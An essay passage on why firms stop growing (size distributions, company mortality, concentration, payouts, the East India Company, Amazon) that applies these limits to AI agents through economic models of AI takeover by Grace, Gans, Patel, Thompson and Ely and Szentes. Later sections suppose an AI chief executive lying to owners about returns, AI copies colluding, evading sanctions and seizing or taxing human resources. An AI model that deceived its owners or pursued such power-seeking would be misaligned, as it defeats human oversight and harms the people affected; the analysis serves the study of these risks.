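| 1,000,000 | 5 or 6 |

Under this rule, firms with 10 to 100 workers employ about as many people in total as firms with 100 to 1,000, because the smaller firms are about a tenth as large but ten times as numerous. *Firm Sizes* (Axtell, 2006) notes that this makes it hard to say what a typical firm is. *Heavy Tailed, but not Zipf*, a later paper on American firms, disputes the exact rule but agrees that very large firms are much more common than they would be if sizes clustered around an average.

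The size differences among these firms can't come from some wanting profit a million times more than others. Lucas's theory could explain the pattern if a few managers are far more talented than the rest. Luck could also explain some of it. Suppose firms start with 100 workers each, and each year a coin flip decides whether a firm grows or shrinks by 10%. After 20 years, a firm that won every flip would have 673 workers and one that lost every flip would have 12, though all of them had the same goal and costs. But Axtell found that real firms' sizes fluctuate quite differently from those in a more sophisticated model of random growth.

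Owners' goals seem to affect growth most among the smallest firms. The economists Erik Hurst and Benjamin Pugsley reported in 2011 that most American small business owners, such as plumbers, lawyers and shopkeepers, had little desire to grow their businesses. They often valued being their own boss and choosing their own hours. They may be consistent and simply prefer these things to a bigger business.

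### Most listed companies don't last long

A firm also stops growing when it ceases to exist. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, studied more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009. A company's risk of disappearing in a given year was roughly the same at any age. Iyengar (2015), in *This is how long your business will last, according to science*, reports that the risk also didn't depend on what the company did, and that the typical half-life was about ten years.

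A half-life of ten years means that a listed company has a 6.7% risk of disappearing each year. Of 1,000 companies listed today, about 500 would be left after ten years, 31 after fifty and one after a century. A company that has been listed for eighty years is no safer than one that listed last year, so size and experience don't seem to make companies more likely to last.

Many of these deaths are not failures, because the researchers counted acquisitions and mergers along with bankruptcies. When one company buys another, the buyer keeps the factories and the customers, and the combined company may go on expanding. The figures are good evidence that few companies last, but weaker evidence that their resources get dispersed.

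Boston Consulting Group's *Die Another Day* (2015) reported that the life span of American listed companies had nearly halved in three decades. This could be consistent with a death rate that is the same at every age, because the report measured the average age of companies when they died. That average falls when many young companies join the stock market, even if each company's yearly risk of dying stays the same.

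Firms that survive also slow down. Connected in Cairo's *Corporate Mortality and the Culture of Failure* (2015) reproduces a chart by Hamilton and Daepp of the sales of about 30,000 listed companies. Small young companies grow quickly, and sales tend to level off as companies mature. The chart adjusts for inflation and for growth in the economy, so a company whose line is flat may still be growing about as fast as the economy.

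### The largest firms hold more than they used to

While individual companies came and went, the largest ones as a group held a growing share of assets. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, collected a century of data on the sizes of American businesses. According to a summary by Chicago Booth, Ma's business school, the share of assets held by the top 1% of companies has risen from 70% to 90% since the 1930s, and the share held by the top 0.1% from 47% to 88%.

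Almost all of the change happened at the very top. Companies in the top 1% but outside the top 0.1% held 23% of assets at the start and only 2% at the end. Sales also became more concentrated, but by less. The American Economic Association reports that the top 1%'s share of sales rose by 20 percentage points between 1959 and 2018.

Costs are the leading explanation. Kwon and colleagues think the long trend fits stronger economies of scale, meaning that a large producer's costs per unit are further below a small one's than they used to be. In an earlier version of the study, they also found that concentration rose most in industries that invested heavily in research and information technology. A company that spends $1 billion on software pays $10 per customer if it has 100 million customers and $1,000 if it has a million. Industries that became more concentrated also increased their output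 faster, which would be surprising if the big companies had grown mainly by keeping rivals out and restricting supply.

Firms presumably wanted profit as much in 1930 as they do now, so a change in goals is a poor explanation for such a long trend. A growing share for the top 0.1% doesn't mean that any one company keeps growing. The United States has several million corporations, so the group contains thousands of companies, and its members change.

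### What companies do with spare cash

The lamp maker that had run out of good projects gave the rest of its money to its owners. If real companies valued size for its own sake, they would keep such money. So the amounts they pay out are a rough test of what drives their growth.

Companies pay their owners through dividends, which are regular cash payments, and buybacks, in which a company buys its own shares from investors. Companies in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, paid shareholders a record $1.685 trillion in the twelve months to September 2025, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *S&P 500 Q3 2025 buybacks post modest 6.2% gain to $249.0 billion*. Dividends were $665 billion of that and buybacks were $1.02 trillion. S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) reported that dividends per share rose in 2025 for the sixteenth year in a row.

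Share buybacks have become more common around the world. Hawker (2026), in *Global share buybacks surge to $1.46trn in 2025*, cites an index in which 52% of companies bought back shares that year, up from 36% a decade earlier. Global buybacks reached $572 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 26.8% on the year before, according to Investment Week's *Global share buybacks jump 26.8% to $572bn as technology overtakes financials* (2026).

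But the largest technology companies have moved sharply in the other direction. Murugaboopathy (2026), in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*, compares the first nine months of 2025 and 2026 for Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. (The two figures marked "about" follow from his other numbers.)

| Five companies together, January to September | 2025 | 2026 |
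|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | about $421 billion | $542.9 billion |
| Capital spending | about $278 billion | $556.9 billion |
| Dividends | $33.9 billion | $37 billion |
| Buybacks | $81.8 billion | $13.6 billion |
| Share of operating cash paid out | 27.4% | 9.3% |

For the first time in records going back to 2011, these businesses spent more on capital investment, mostly data centres and chips for AI, than they generated in cash. They covered their payouts from reserves, borrowing or share sales. Alphabet and Meta, which had bought back $66.5 billion of shares in the first nine months of 2025, bought back none in 2026.

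Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan to keep spending. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up their end-of-October forecasts for 2026 investment: about $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Google, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta. The total is $720–740 billion, up from at least $640 billion in the January forecasts. The new total is more than two-fifths of what S&P 500 companies returned to shareholders in the twelve months to September 2025.

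These companies stopped giving money back when they saw a new use for it, as a firm with an unlimited goal and limited opportunities would. A firm that had already met its goal would have kept paying out. The lamp maker likewise built its warehouse once the expected return rose from 5% to 8%.

However, the same switch would occur if managers preferred running bigger companies and AI gave them a reason investors would accept. Each company may also be investing because it fears losing customers to the other four. Dividends are the least informative evidence, since investors treat them as a commitment and companies avoid cutting them even when they have better uses for the money.

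A payout limits the size of the firm that makes it, but not how much the firm's owners can accumulate. An investor who receives a dividend can invest the money in a company that is still expanding. In the third quarter of 2026 Alphabet raised about $12.4 billion by selling shares and $29 billion by borrowing, and some of that money had probably come from other companies' payouts.

### A company that conquered territory

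The English East India Company grew further beyond its original business than almost any other firm. Elizabeth I chartered it on 31 December 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. Its merchants raised about £68,000 for the first voyage. For a century and a half it mainly traded, first in pepper and later in cotton cloth, silk and tea. A richer Dutch company kept it out of most of the spice islands.

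In 1757 the East India Company's army defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the company the right to collect land taxes there. The company could now pay for soldiers with taxes and use the soldiers to win more taxable territory. Its employees in India also made private fortunes from gifts and from trading on their own account, so the people who decided whether to fight could gain from a war that cost the shareholders money.

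The East India Company's directors in London had little control over its officials in India. A letter took about half a year to reach Calcutta, and by the time the directors' objection to a war arrived, the war was often over. In Williamson's account, control loss usually leaves the top manager with less output than she intended, but here it left the directors with more territory than they had wanted.

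Indian states resisted the company for decades, and lenders and Parliament also restrained it. It nearly went bankrupt in 1772, and in 1773 Parliament lent it £1.4 million and capped its dividend at 6% until it repaid the loan. In 1784 Parliament put it under a government board and declared that conquest in India was "repugnant to the wish, the honour and policy" of the nation. Richard Wellesley, who became governor-general in 1798, nevertheless conquered Mysore, fought the Marathas and ran up large debts before London replaced him in 1805.

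Parliament ended most of the East India Company's monopoly in 1813 and its remaining trade in 1833. Shareholders then received a fixed dividend of 10.5% a year, paid out of Indian taxes, so further conquest could not increase their dividends. Yet the company annexed Sindh in 1843, Punjab in 1849 and Awadh in 1856. By then the British government had final authority over policy, so these annexations reflect imperial politics more than the pursuit of profit. After the rebellion of 1857, Parliament transferred the company's territories to the Crown, and it dissolved the company in 1874.

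Profit explains the company's early growth well, but from the 1760s the interests of its employees, and later those of the state, explain more of it. For much of the period the shareholders, the directors and the men in India wanted different things, though someone who looked only at the map in 1856 might have inferred a single agent that always wanted more land.

### A company that reinvests almost everything

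Jeff Bezos founded Amazon in 1994 to sell books online. It expanded into other goods, then into running a marketplace for other sellers, and from 2006 into renting out computing power through Amazon Web Services. Most firms this old pay their owners something, but Murugaboopathy notes that Amazon pays no dividend and has not bought back shares since 2022. Amazon has therefore grown mainly because it has had new markets to enter and a policy of investing in them. In the lamp maker example's terms, its managers keep finding an eighth market that they expect to earn more than it costs to organize.

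AI demand is the latest of these opportunities. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, calls it a "once in a lifetime opportunity", according to Fitzgerald, and expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. He says it would be more convenient to spread the investment over 25 years, but that Amazon doesn't have that option. Competition probably explains some of the hurry, because customers who move to Microsoft's rival service may not come back. That service grew by 48% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

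Amazon's ability to raise money is now the main limit on its growth. Its free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) was −$42.4 billion over the twelve months to September 2026, against +$14.8 billion a year earlier. It raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt in the third quarter alone. Its shares fell about 7% after it reported results, partly because earnings missed analysts' expectations.

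Investors seem to judge whether growth will be profitable, rather than simply punishing spending. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% on similar investment and slower growth in search, while Microsoft's rose by about 4% despite its own heavy spending. Suppliers can also limit growth. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity it had ordered.

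Regulators have had less effect. In the third quarter of 2025 Amazon recorded a $2.5 billion settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection and competition agency, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Reports Strong Q3 Amid AI and Cloud Expansion*. That was about a week's share of the $130.7 billion in cash its operations generated over the preceding year. But in January 2024 Amazon gave up its attempt to buy iRobot, a maker of robot vacuum cleaners, after European regulators objected.

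Amazon also planned job cuts as it expanded, setting aside $1.8 billion for severance pay in the same quarter as the settlement. A profit-maximizing firm should cut workers it doesn't need even while it spends record amounts on data centres, whereas a manager who wanted the largest possible organization would be reluctant to cut them.

No firm has grown without bound. If the East India Company's first £68,000 had grown by 10% a year until the Crown took over in 1858, it would have become more than £3,000 trillion, far more than everything on Earth was worth. Many companies grow that fast for a decade, but none could do so for a few centuries. Whatever a firm's goal, rivals, lenders, governments or a lack of customers will eventually stop its growth.

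### Growth that the owners don't want

Some growth happens because a firm fails to act as one coherent agent, as the economist Michael Jensen argued in 1986 in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*. Managers gain from size, because a larger company gives them more power and usually more pay. They and the owners therefore disagree about what to do with the cash left after the company has paid for every worthwhile project. Jensen called this remainder free cash flow, a term that has a broader meaning in company accounts.

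Jensen's main example was the oil industry. Oil prices rose enormously in the 1970s, which gave the companies a lot of cash. Demand then fell and the industry needed to shrink, but managers kept spending heavily on exploration and bought companies in businesses they knew little about. Jensen saw debt as a remedy, because managers can postpone a dividend but have to pay interest. He also thought hostile takeovers helped.

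The lamp maker's $300 warehouse, at its original return of $15 a year, is worth only 15 / 0.07, or about $214, to owners who can earn 7% elsewhere. Suppose the manager builds it anyway because she likes running a larger firm. A year later the owners replace her, and the new manager sells it for $214. The firm again has no warehouse, and it has lost $86 on the purchase and sale.

This resembles a money pump, although each manager was consistent. The first wanted size and the second wanted profit, so the firm behaved like Grace's company with its three chief executives. The firm expanded, but a more coherent one would have stayed smaller.

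In *Wealth Destruction on a Massive Scale?* (2005), Sara Moeller, Frederik Schlingemann and René Stulz estimated the losses from a wave of acquisitions by measuring how the buyers' share prices moved around the announcement of each deal. Between 1998 and 2001, the buyers' shareholders lost about 12 cents for every dollar spent on acquisitions, or $240 billion in total. In all of the 1980s, they lost $7 billion, or 1.6 cents per dollar.

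A small number of deals by companies with extremely high share prices caused the whole loss. Without those deals, the buyers' shareholders would have gained. So most acquisitions in the period were not empire building, at least in investors' judgement at the time. A buyer's share price can also fall on the day of an announcement for reasons other than empire building, such as investors suspecting that the buyer has run out of projects of its own or that its shares were already overpriced.

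Jensen's theory fits the technology companies of 2026 less well than it fits the oil companies. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta spent more in the third quarter than their operations brought in, so they must persuade lenders and investors to supply the rest, which is the kind of check Jensen wanted. That check is incomplete, because Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and other shareholders can sell their shares but can't overrule him. Nobody knows yet whether the data centres will earn more than they cost, and until that is known, nobody can tell from the spending alone whether the managers are serving the owners or themselves.

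### Growth through selection

A population of firms can become more expansive even if no individual firm does. Armen Alchian set out the underlying idea in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knew which road had them could predict where travellers would be a day later, even though none of them had planned a route. Similarly, firms that make a profit survive, whether they made it through calculation, habit or luck.

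Suppose two firms start at the same size and each earns 10% a year on its assets. The first reinvests everything and grows by 10% a year, while the second reinvests half, pays the rest to its owners, and grows by 5%.

| Years | First firm's size | Second firm's size | First firm's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 61% |
| 25 | 10.8 | 3.4 | 76% |
| 50 | 117 | 11.5 | 91% |
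| 100 | 13,781 | 131.5 | 99% |

Both firms are coherent and equally good at business, and they differ only in what their owners want done with the profit. The second firm's owners have not wasted anything, because over the 50 years they receive payments worth about 10.5 times the firm's starting size. But someone who picked a random dollar of business assets in year 50 would have a 91% chance of picking one held by the firm that reinvests everything, and might conclude that firms by nature want to grow.

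Selection can even favour a wasteful firm over an efficient one. Suppose a third firm loses a tenth of its profit through inconsistent decisions, and so earns only 9% a year. If it reinvested everything, after 50 years it would be 74 times its starting size, more than six times the size of the coherent firm that pays out half. In this example, willingness to expand matters much more than coherence. Omohundro's argument begins with pressure on agents to stop wasting resources, but the pressure to expand here comes from selection and doesn't require agents to be coherent.

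The example depends on each firm earning 10% at any size. Suppose instead that neither can grow beyond 20 times its starting size, because it runs out of customers. The first firm reaches the limit after about 32 years and the second after about 62, and from then on they are the same size. Selection then gives the expansive firm only a temporary lead.

A higher risk of disappearing can also cancel the advantage of reinvesting. Suppose there are many firms of each kind, and those that pay out half their profits have the 6.7% yearly risk of disappearing that Daepp and colleagues' half-life implies. If reinvesting everything raised that risk to about 10.9%, perhaps because such firms borrow more or keep less cash for bad years, the two groups would always hold equal shares of the total on average.

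The payout figures suggest that selection of this kind has been weak among listed companies. If it were strong, companies that pay out much of their profits should have become rare, yet the proportion buying back their own stock rose from 36% to 52% in a decade. One reason is that investors can move money between companies. If the second firm's owners put their payments into other businesses earning 10%, their total wealth would also grow 117-fold, although their original firm stayed much smaller. Selection would then favour owners who reinvest, whichever companies they own, and stock market data on individual companies would not show this.

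## Whether the limits on firms would hold for AI agents

Companies pursue profit, they don't share all of society's goals, and the largest can do things that no individual can. None of them has taken over the world. Grace builds an objection on this fact. She outlines the usual case for expecting a catastrophe from advanced AI, then writes it out again with corporations in place of AI systems:

- Corporations will probably be goal-directed. Goal-directed behaviour makes money, and coherence arguments suggest that a somewhat goal-directed entity will become more so.
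- Their goals will probably be terrible for people. Nobody knows how to write down human values, and a corporation that only maximizes revenue may be useful until it has enough influence to harm society in pursuit of more.
- Such corporations could take control of the future, either suddenly or by gradually accumulating power, because a corporation has far more intelligence than a person.

A few steps of the argument don't carry over to corporations, such as one about how machine learning produces goals, but Grace doesn't think the argument needs them. Corporations cause real problems of this kind, yet few people expect them to end humanity, so she concludes that the original argument proves too much. Perhaps corporations are safe because they are made up of people who can restrain them, or because they aren't smart or coherent enough. But then the argument about AI has to include these limits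 and a reason AI systems would lack them.

Her objection also applies to the step from coherence to expansion. Real firms come fairly close to being coherent and insatiable, but none has expanded without limit.

### Why no corporation has outgrown humanity

Defenders of the original case reply that a corporation has no clear way to become more powerful than everyone else combined. A company with two million workers employs about one in four thousand people worldwide. Those workers only partly share its goals, and coordinating them is expensive. An AI system could grow by running more copies on more computers, without hiring anyone.

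This reply supplies the missing premise, but it compares a growing AI with an unchanging world. People will also get better at controlling AI systems and may use some of them to restrain others. A modern soldier could defeat many ancient ones but can't conquer a modern country alone, because its defenders have modern weapons too. A general who wants to seize power has to persuade other soldiers to join him, and many coups fail at that point. AI systems might find it easier to cooperate, particularly if they are copies of one another.

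Others reply that Grace chose the wrong organizations. The most powerful human organizations are governments, and their record is much worse. Governments have killed people on a scale that no modern company has approached, and they have built nuclear arsenals and come close to using them. Companies look less dangerous partly because governments don't let them keep such weapons. The East India Company, which had an army, was very dangerous. But no government has ever ruled everyone or lasted forever.

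Grace is still right that the argument for catastrophe needs an extra premise. Corporations are goal-directed and have imperfect goals, yet they have not caused a catastrophe, so these two traits are not enough to produce one. But their good record is weak evidence that AI systems would behave equally well, because several different limits could explain it, and some of them may apply only to organizations of people.

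### Running out of buyers

The lamp maker that could make lamps at no cost still stopped at 100. An AI system that ran the factory for profit would stop there too, because the limit comes from the buyers.

A firm with AI managers might enter many more markets, however. In the earlier example, each new market earned the firm $360 and cost $50 more to organize than the last, so the firm entered seven. If AI managers cut the organizing costs to a tenth, so that the first market cost $5, the second $10 and so on, the firm would enter 72. Its total profit would rise from $1,120 to $12,780. Its customers' incomes would still limit what all its products together could earn.

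An AI that wanted a product for itself would not need customers. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) gives an economic model of such an AI, using Nick Bostrom's example of one that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. With today's technology, it could use only certain metals and some equipment, so most of the world's resources would be worthless to it. But it could use some of its resources to learn how to make paperclips from other things.

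Suppose that spending θ units on research makes 20 × √θ units usable. The AI does best by spending 100 units, which makes 200 usable and leaves 100 for paperclips. If it spent 121, it would have 220 usable units but only 99 left for paperclips. So an agent that always wants more and doesn't need buyers can still stop expanding, because each extra unit of research makes fewer additional units usable. If every unit of research instead made two more units usable, the AI would keep going until it had used everything.

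Demand dependably limits an AI that sells things to people for money, but it does not limit an AI that wants the things themselves.

### Copies in place of staff

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, Patel (2025) imagines a company in which AI systems do every job, including the chief executive's. He says he is only 25% sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work.

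His example is Google, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't personally oversee 200,000 employees and so relies on filtered reports and about 30,000 middle managers. Copies of an AI Pichai could replace all those managers, review every change to the company's software and handle every negotiation. A central copy would then absorb what the others had learned, from summaries or through direct changes to its parameters. The company could also copy a team that had worked well and assign the copies to a thousand projects.

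This could remove the limit on firm size that Williamson called control loss. If the loss were 1% per level instead of 10%, the firm that stopped at 111,111 people would keep growing until it had 59 levels and more workers than the Earth has atoms. So control loss could stop mattering even if AI copies understood each other imperfectly.

Control loss is partly a human weakness. Computers copy files exactly, unlike the people who turned a drawing of an owl into a cat by copying it one after another. But a subordinate who receives an exact copy of an order still has to interpret it, and two copies of the same AI may interpret it differently if they have seen different customers. Summaries also leave things out, whether a person or an AI writes them. Patel suggests in a note that some narrowing of communication is useful, because it forces the sender to work out what matters. AI systems would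 probably lose much less than people do at each level of a hierarchy, but nobody has measured how much less in a company of any size.

The limit on a manager's attention, which Lucas used to explain firm size, should weaken too. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) models a head office and N local managers, such as a café chain and the people who run its cafés. Either the head office owns the cafés or the managers do. Central ownership lets the head office coordinate the cafés, which multiplies the value of extra effort by a factor λ (lambda). Local ownership gives each manager a stronger reason to work hard, because she could still earn something if she fell out with the head office. α (alpha) is the share of her effort's value that she could realize alone.

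The head office can coordinate only K of the N cafés, because it can't process information about all of them. Central ownership is sure to be better if

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) / (N − 1))

For ten cafés and an α of one half, the threshold falls steeply as K rises:

| Cafés the head office can coordinate | Coordination gain (λ) that guarantees central ownership is better |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8.1 |
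| 5 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 1.6 |

AI raises K, so central control is worthwhile even when the gains from coordination are modest. It also makes local knowledge easier to transfer. A café manager knows what her neighbourhood likes to eat, and if she can't pass this on, in the model it is better for her to own the café. Once an AI system has learned it from her sales records, the head office depends on her less. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and local managers with less independence.

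The evidence comes mostly from older technology. In the 1980s, the head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, how much staff to call in and when to hand out free samples. From 1987, a satellite network connected every Walmart store to headquarters, and central managers decided what each store would stock. These cases show that firms centralize decisions when information travels more easily, but not how far centralization can go.

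The model still assumes that local managers need a reason to make an effort, and copies of a single AI might not need one. In the brake company example, the manager stopped making an extra effort once she expected to lose half the savings. An AI manager that cared only about the combined company's profit would make the effort anyway, so Williamson's objection to buying every supplier and leaving each one alone would be much weaker.

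Besides working less hard than their employers would like, human staff refuse illegal orders, report crimes and quit. A company that replaced them all with AI agents would lose that check. But the aims of staff can also push a firm to expand, as they did at the East India Company and in the oil companies Jensen described. A firm of perfectly loyal AI workers would therefore follow its goal more closely, which in some cases would make it smaller.

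Some limits on central control would remain even in a firm with no people. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a rover on Mars has to make some decisions alone, and an aircraft or trading system may have to react before a distant head office can answer. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also expect contracts between machines to remain incomplete, since nobody can list every situation in advance and the machines create new ones. Patel adds that a firm needs an outside measure of whether its plans work, which profits and losses provide today. A giant firm that mostly traded with itself could drift from what its customers want without noticing. Like Mises's argument about market prices, this argument would apply to any planner that can make mistakes.

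### Cheaper deals with outsiders

AI could also make firms smaller by cutting the costs Coase described, those of using a market. AI agents could compare thousands of suppliers, negotiate with all of them at once and write detailed contracts for tiny jobs. If that became cheap enough, the lamp maker would buy nearly everything it needs. Suppose its cost of dealing with outsiders fell from $32 per job to $8 while its organizing costs stayed at $5 for the first job, $10 for the second and so on. It would then do one job itself instead of six.

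Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow for a similar effect. If the head office's own expertise becomes easy to transfer, a local shop can acquire it and may no longer need the head office. A small café with a good AI adviser might plan its menu as well as a chain does.

Whether AI agents make firms larger depends on whether they improve coordination within firms more than dealings between firms. Copies of one AI that work for the same owner can share everything they know, while agents of different owners have reasons to mislead each other. This gives large firms an advantage, unless agents become good at verifying what strangers tell them. Patel thinks firms will probably become much larger, though he doesn't think a single giant firm is inevitable.

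Firm size may be the wrong measure of expansion, however. Today a person usually has one employer, but copies of the same AI could run ten thousand small companies. If those copies cooperated toward a common goal, they would act like a single large agent, even though each company was tiny. Small firms would be reassuring only if the agents inside them had different goals or served different owners.

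### Owners who can't follow the business

Shareholders limit a firm's growth by asking for dividends, selling their shares or replacing the managers. Patel expects this check to weaken in automated firms, because the AI workers would know everything about the firm while the shareholders would know no more than they do now. He counts this as the major exception to his claim that automated firms would have no conflicts between owners and staff.

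Suppose an AI chief executive says that a $300 warehouse will earn $30 a year. The owners agree because they could earn only $21 elsewhere, at 7%. If the true figure is $15, they would have done better elsewhere, but an AI that lies well could blame a weak economy. An AI that wanted to maximize the owners' wealth would have told them the true figure and paid out the $300. Wanting money gives the owners a reason to want restraint, but they can enforce it only if they can check what the managers tell them. Better auditing, perhaps by AI systems that work for the shareholders, could restore some of that ability.

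Even owners who care about more than profit may not be able to limit the harm that AI does, because they don't control their rivals. The economic model in *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?* assumes that AI with human-level abilities is risky, that safe versions are possible, and that some funders would pay for them at the expense of profit. In the model, these funders still can't minimize the harm, because profit-seeking firms release unrestricted products. This limit applies whether the owners' staff are people or AI agents.

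### An AI that can't trust its helpers

Gans's main result is that a paperclip-making AI might decline to seek power for the same reason that people should hesitate to build it. His model uses an economy adapted from Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, in which the strong can take everything the weak own without spending any resources. The AI starts with no strength but can buy it with resources. If each increase in strength brings in more resources than the AI spends on it, the AI keeps buying until it is stronger than everyone and takes everything.

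He then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other, specialized AIs, and that gaining power requires a specialist whose goal is power. The paperclip AI can foresee that this specialist would become stronger than itself and take its resources too, leaving no metal for paperclips. So it never switches the specialist on, and it acquires resources only through trade. It is willing to switch on research specialists, because they have no power and it can withhold resources from them.

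Gans published a version of the paper in the journal *AI & Society* in 2026. The AI in the model would still accumulate as much as it could by trading. The model removes only one way of expanding, seizing what others own.

The result fails if the AI can make itself stronger without creating a separate agent and the stronger version keeps the original goal. In that case the AI takes everything, as it did before Gans added his assumptions. He says his paper can't settle whether an AI could improve itself this way, and he thinks researchers should concentrate on that question.

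It might also fail if an AI were much better than people at giving its creations the right goals. The paperclip AI could tell the specialist to gather power, hand over the resources and switch itself off. Gans doubts this would work because the specialist couldn't be certain it would never be needed again. It would therefore stay on, and it might keep using resources to gain power in case it needed more.

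His proof also assumes that betrayal is certain. If it were only likely, an AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible might take the chance. Suppose it has 10 units of resources, each enough to make one paperclip, and that a loyal specialist would bring it 1,000 units while a disloyal one would leave it with nothing. On average, it gains by switching the specialist on if the chance of loyalty is above 1%. The agent with two wants, which cared very little about anything beyond its first 10 units, would need to be about 99.3% sure that the specialist was loyal. The risk of disloyal helpers therefore restrains extreme agents much less than modest ones.

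### When taking everything doesn't pay

Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, drops Gans's assumption and grants that an AI far more capable than people can control its helpers. The AI gives no weight to human welfare and wants the zinc that people own to make paperclips. Thompson asks when the AI would choose not to take all the zinc, and removes people's protections one by one.

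Law is the first protection. Suppose trading for the zinc is worth 50 to the AI, getting away with theft is worth 80, and theft followed by punishment is worth −20. People lose 60 if they accept a theft and 40 if they punish it. They will punish it, and the AI can predict this, so it will trade. If people lost 70 by punishing a theft instead, they would accept it, and the AI would steal.

Thompson suggests fines, caps on electricity and computing power, loss of internet access, and a deposit that the AI forfeits if it misbehaves. These would hurt any agent that needs resources, even one without a conscience or a fear of prison. But they work only if people can still impose them, and a sufficiently capable AI might evade them all. Corporations can't do that at present, so their obedience is poor evidence about an agent that can.

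When sanctions fail, rivals may help. Thompson imagines several equally strong AIs that can't rob one another. If one of them takes everything from the people near it, they can move what they produce with to a rival that takes less. An AI that expects this may prefer to skim a moderate amount every year. Let S be what it gets by taking everything once, s what it gets in each later year, T what it gets each year by skimming, and δ (delta) how much a benefit next year counts compared with the same benefit now. Skimming is at least as good if

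δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the AI skims when δ is at least two-thirds. This protection disappears if the AIs collude, if every rival is equally greedy, or if people can't leave. None of these conditions depends on human nature, though copies of one AI might collude more easily than human executives do.

People can't leave if a single AI rules everyone, but Thompson thinks most of the argument still holds. An AI that takes everything this year leaves people with little reason or ability to produce next year, so a patient AI would tax them instead. He borrows this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who used it to explain why a settled dictator may plunder less than a passing bandit. The condition is the same as before, with taxes in place of skimming. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan.

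Some researchers hope to build AI systems that care only about the near future, because short-term goals give an agent less reason to seize power. But Thompson warns that an already powerful AI with short-term goals would plunder more, because it wouldn't care about next year's harvest. Both can be right, since impatience makes an agent less willing to spend years acquiring power but more destructive if it already has power.

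Thompson's argument depends most heavily on people remaining worth more to the AI alive and working than whatever would replace them. He defends this with comparative advantage, the idea that both sides can gain from trade even when one is better at everything. An AI that can design spacecraft may prefer to leave zinc mining to people because its own time is better spent on spacecraft. But people also use land, energy and metal. Suppose the AI could take all of these and use them to run its own zinc machines, earning 50 a year after costs. The table shows the value to the AI of each option, counting later years at the rate δ.

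| Value of next year's benefits (δ) | Tax people 40 a year | Take 100, then get 10 a year | Take 100, then get 50 a year from machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 110 | 150 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 190 | 550 |
| 0.99 | 4,000 | 1,090 | 5,050 |

If only people can produce, a patient AI that taxes them has reason to protect them. Once machines yield more than the tax does, the AI gains by replacing people, and a patient AI gains more than an impatient one. Farmers faced a similar choice between horses and tractors, and they replaced most of their horses despite the horses' comparative advantage.

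In Thompson's hardest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves nothing worth stealing, so the AI has to pay in advance if it wants more. Suppose the zinc is worth 40 to the AI when delivered, and ignoring people and looking elsewhere is worth 30. The AI will pay if it values later benefits at least 75% as much as immediate ones. Otherwise it leaves people alone with very little. This requires that people can withhold their work and that the AI has no use for the mines themselves. Thompson adapts the case from research on bandits and traders in west central Africa, where the bandits had no machines that could do the traders' work.

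According to Thompson, the worst outcome requires that people can't punish the AI, that they can't escape it, and that it is short-sighted. The example with machines suggests that the AI doesn't have to be short-sighted. His standard for avoiding catastrophe is also low. He argues that an AI that enslaved people would keep them productive, since an owner loses by ruining its workers. People would survive under such an AI, but they would have lost control of their future, which is the outcome that Thorstad's Catastrophic Goal Pursuit describes.

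Thompson's AI is as acquisitive as the profit-maximizing firm. Like the lamp maker that sells fewer lamps than it could, it takes less this year because taking more now would reduce its total gains. Its behaviour will change if its costs change.

### Machines that copy themselves

Patel expects competition to favour automated firms partly because they could copy themselves. He quotes the essayist Gwern Branwen, who says that excellent companies don't clone themselves and take over every market because they consist of people, whom nobody can copy. An AI firm could copy its best staff and methods exactly. If so, the kind of selection Alchian described could be much stronger among AI firms than it seems to be among listed companies.

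*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) shows how selection could produce endless expansion even if no machine wants to expand. In their model, each firm uses a machine that makes both new machines and goods for people. Software determines the split, and the machine installs a copy of this software on every new machine it builds. The firm decides only how much electricity to supply. Electricity is scarce, so machines that build more machines take resources away from people.

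In the best outcome for people, each machine builds exactly one replacement and uses the rest of its electricity to make consumer goods. But a copying error could produce a machine that builds 1.1 replacements on average. If buyers can't tell the two kinds apart, both sell for the same price and get the same amount of electricity. Even if only one machine in a million has the error at first, those with the error will outnumber the others after about 145 generations, or about 1,390 if they build 1.01 replacements. Further errors can produce machines that build even more copies, and these can spread in the same way until each machine gets only enough electricity to replace itself and people get nothing.

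If buyers could see exactly what each machine's software does, the market could prevent this. Nobody would pay much for machines that copy themselves too often, so firms would have little reason to supply them with electricity, and those machines would die out. But Ely and Szentes find that the market fails to prevent it if buyers' information is even slightly imperfect, and that the only stable outcome is then one in which people consume nothing.

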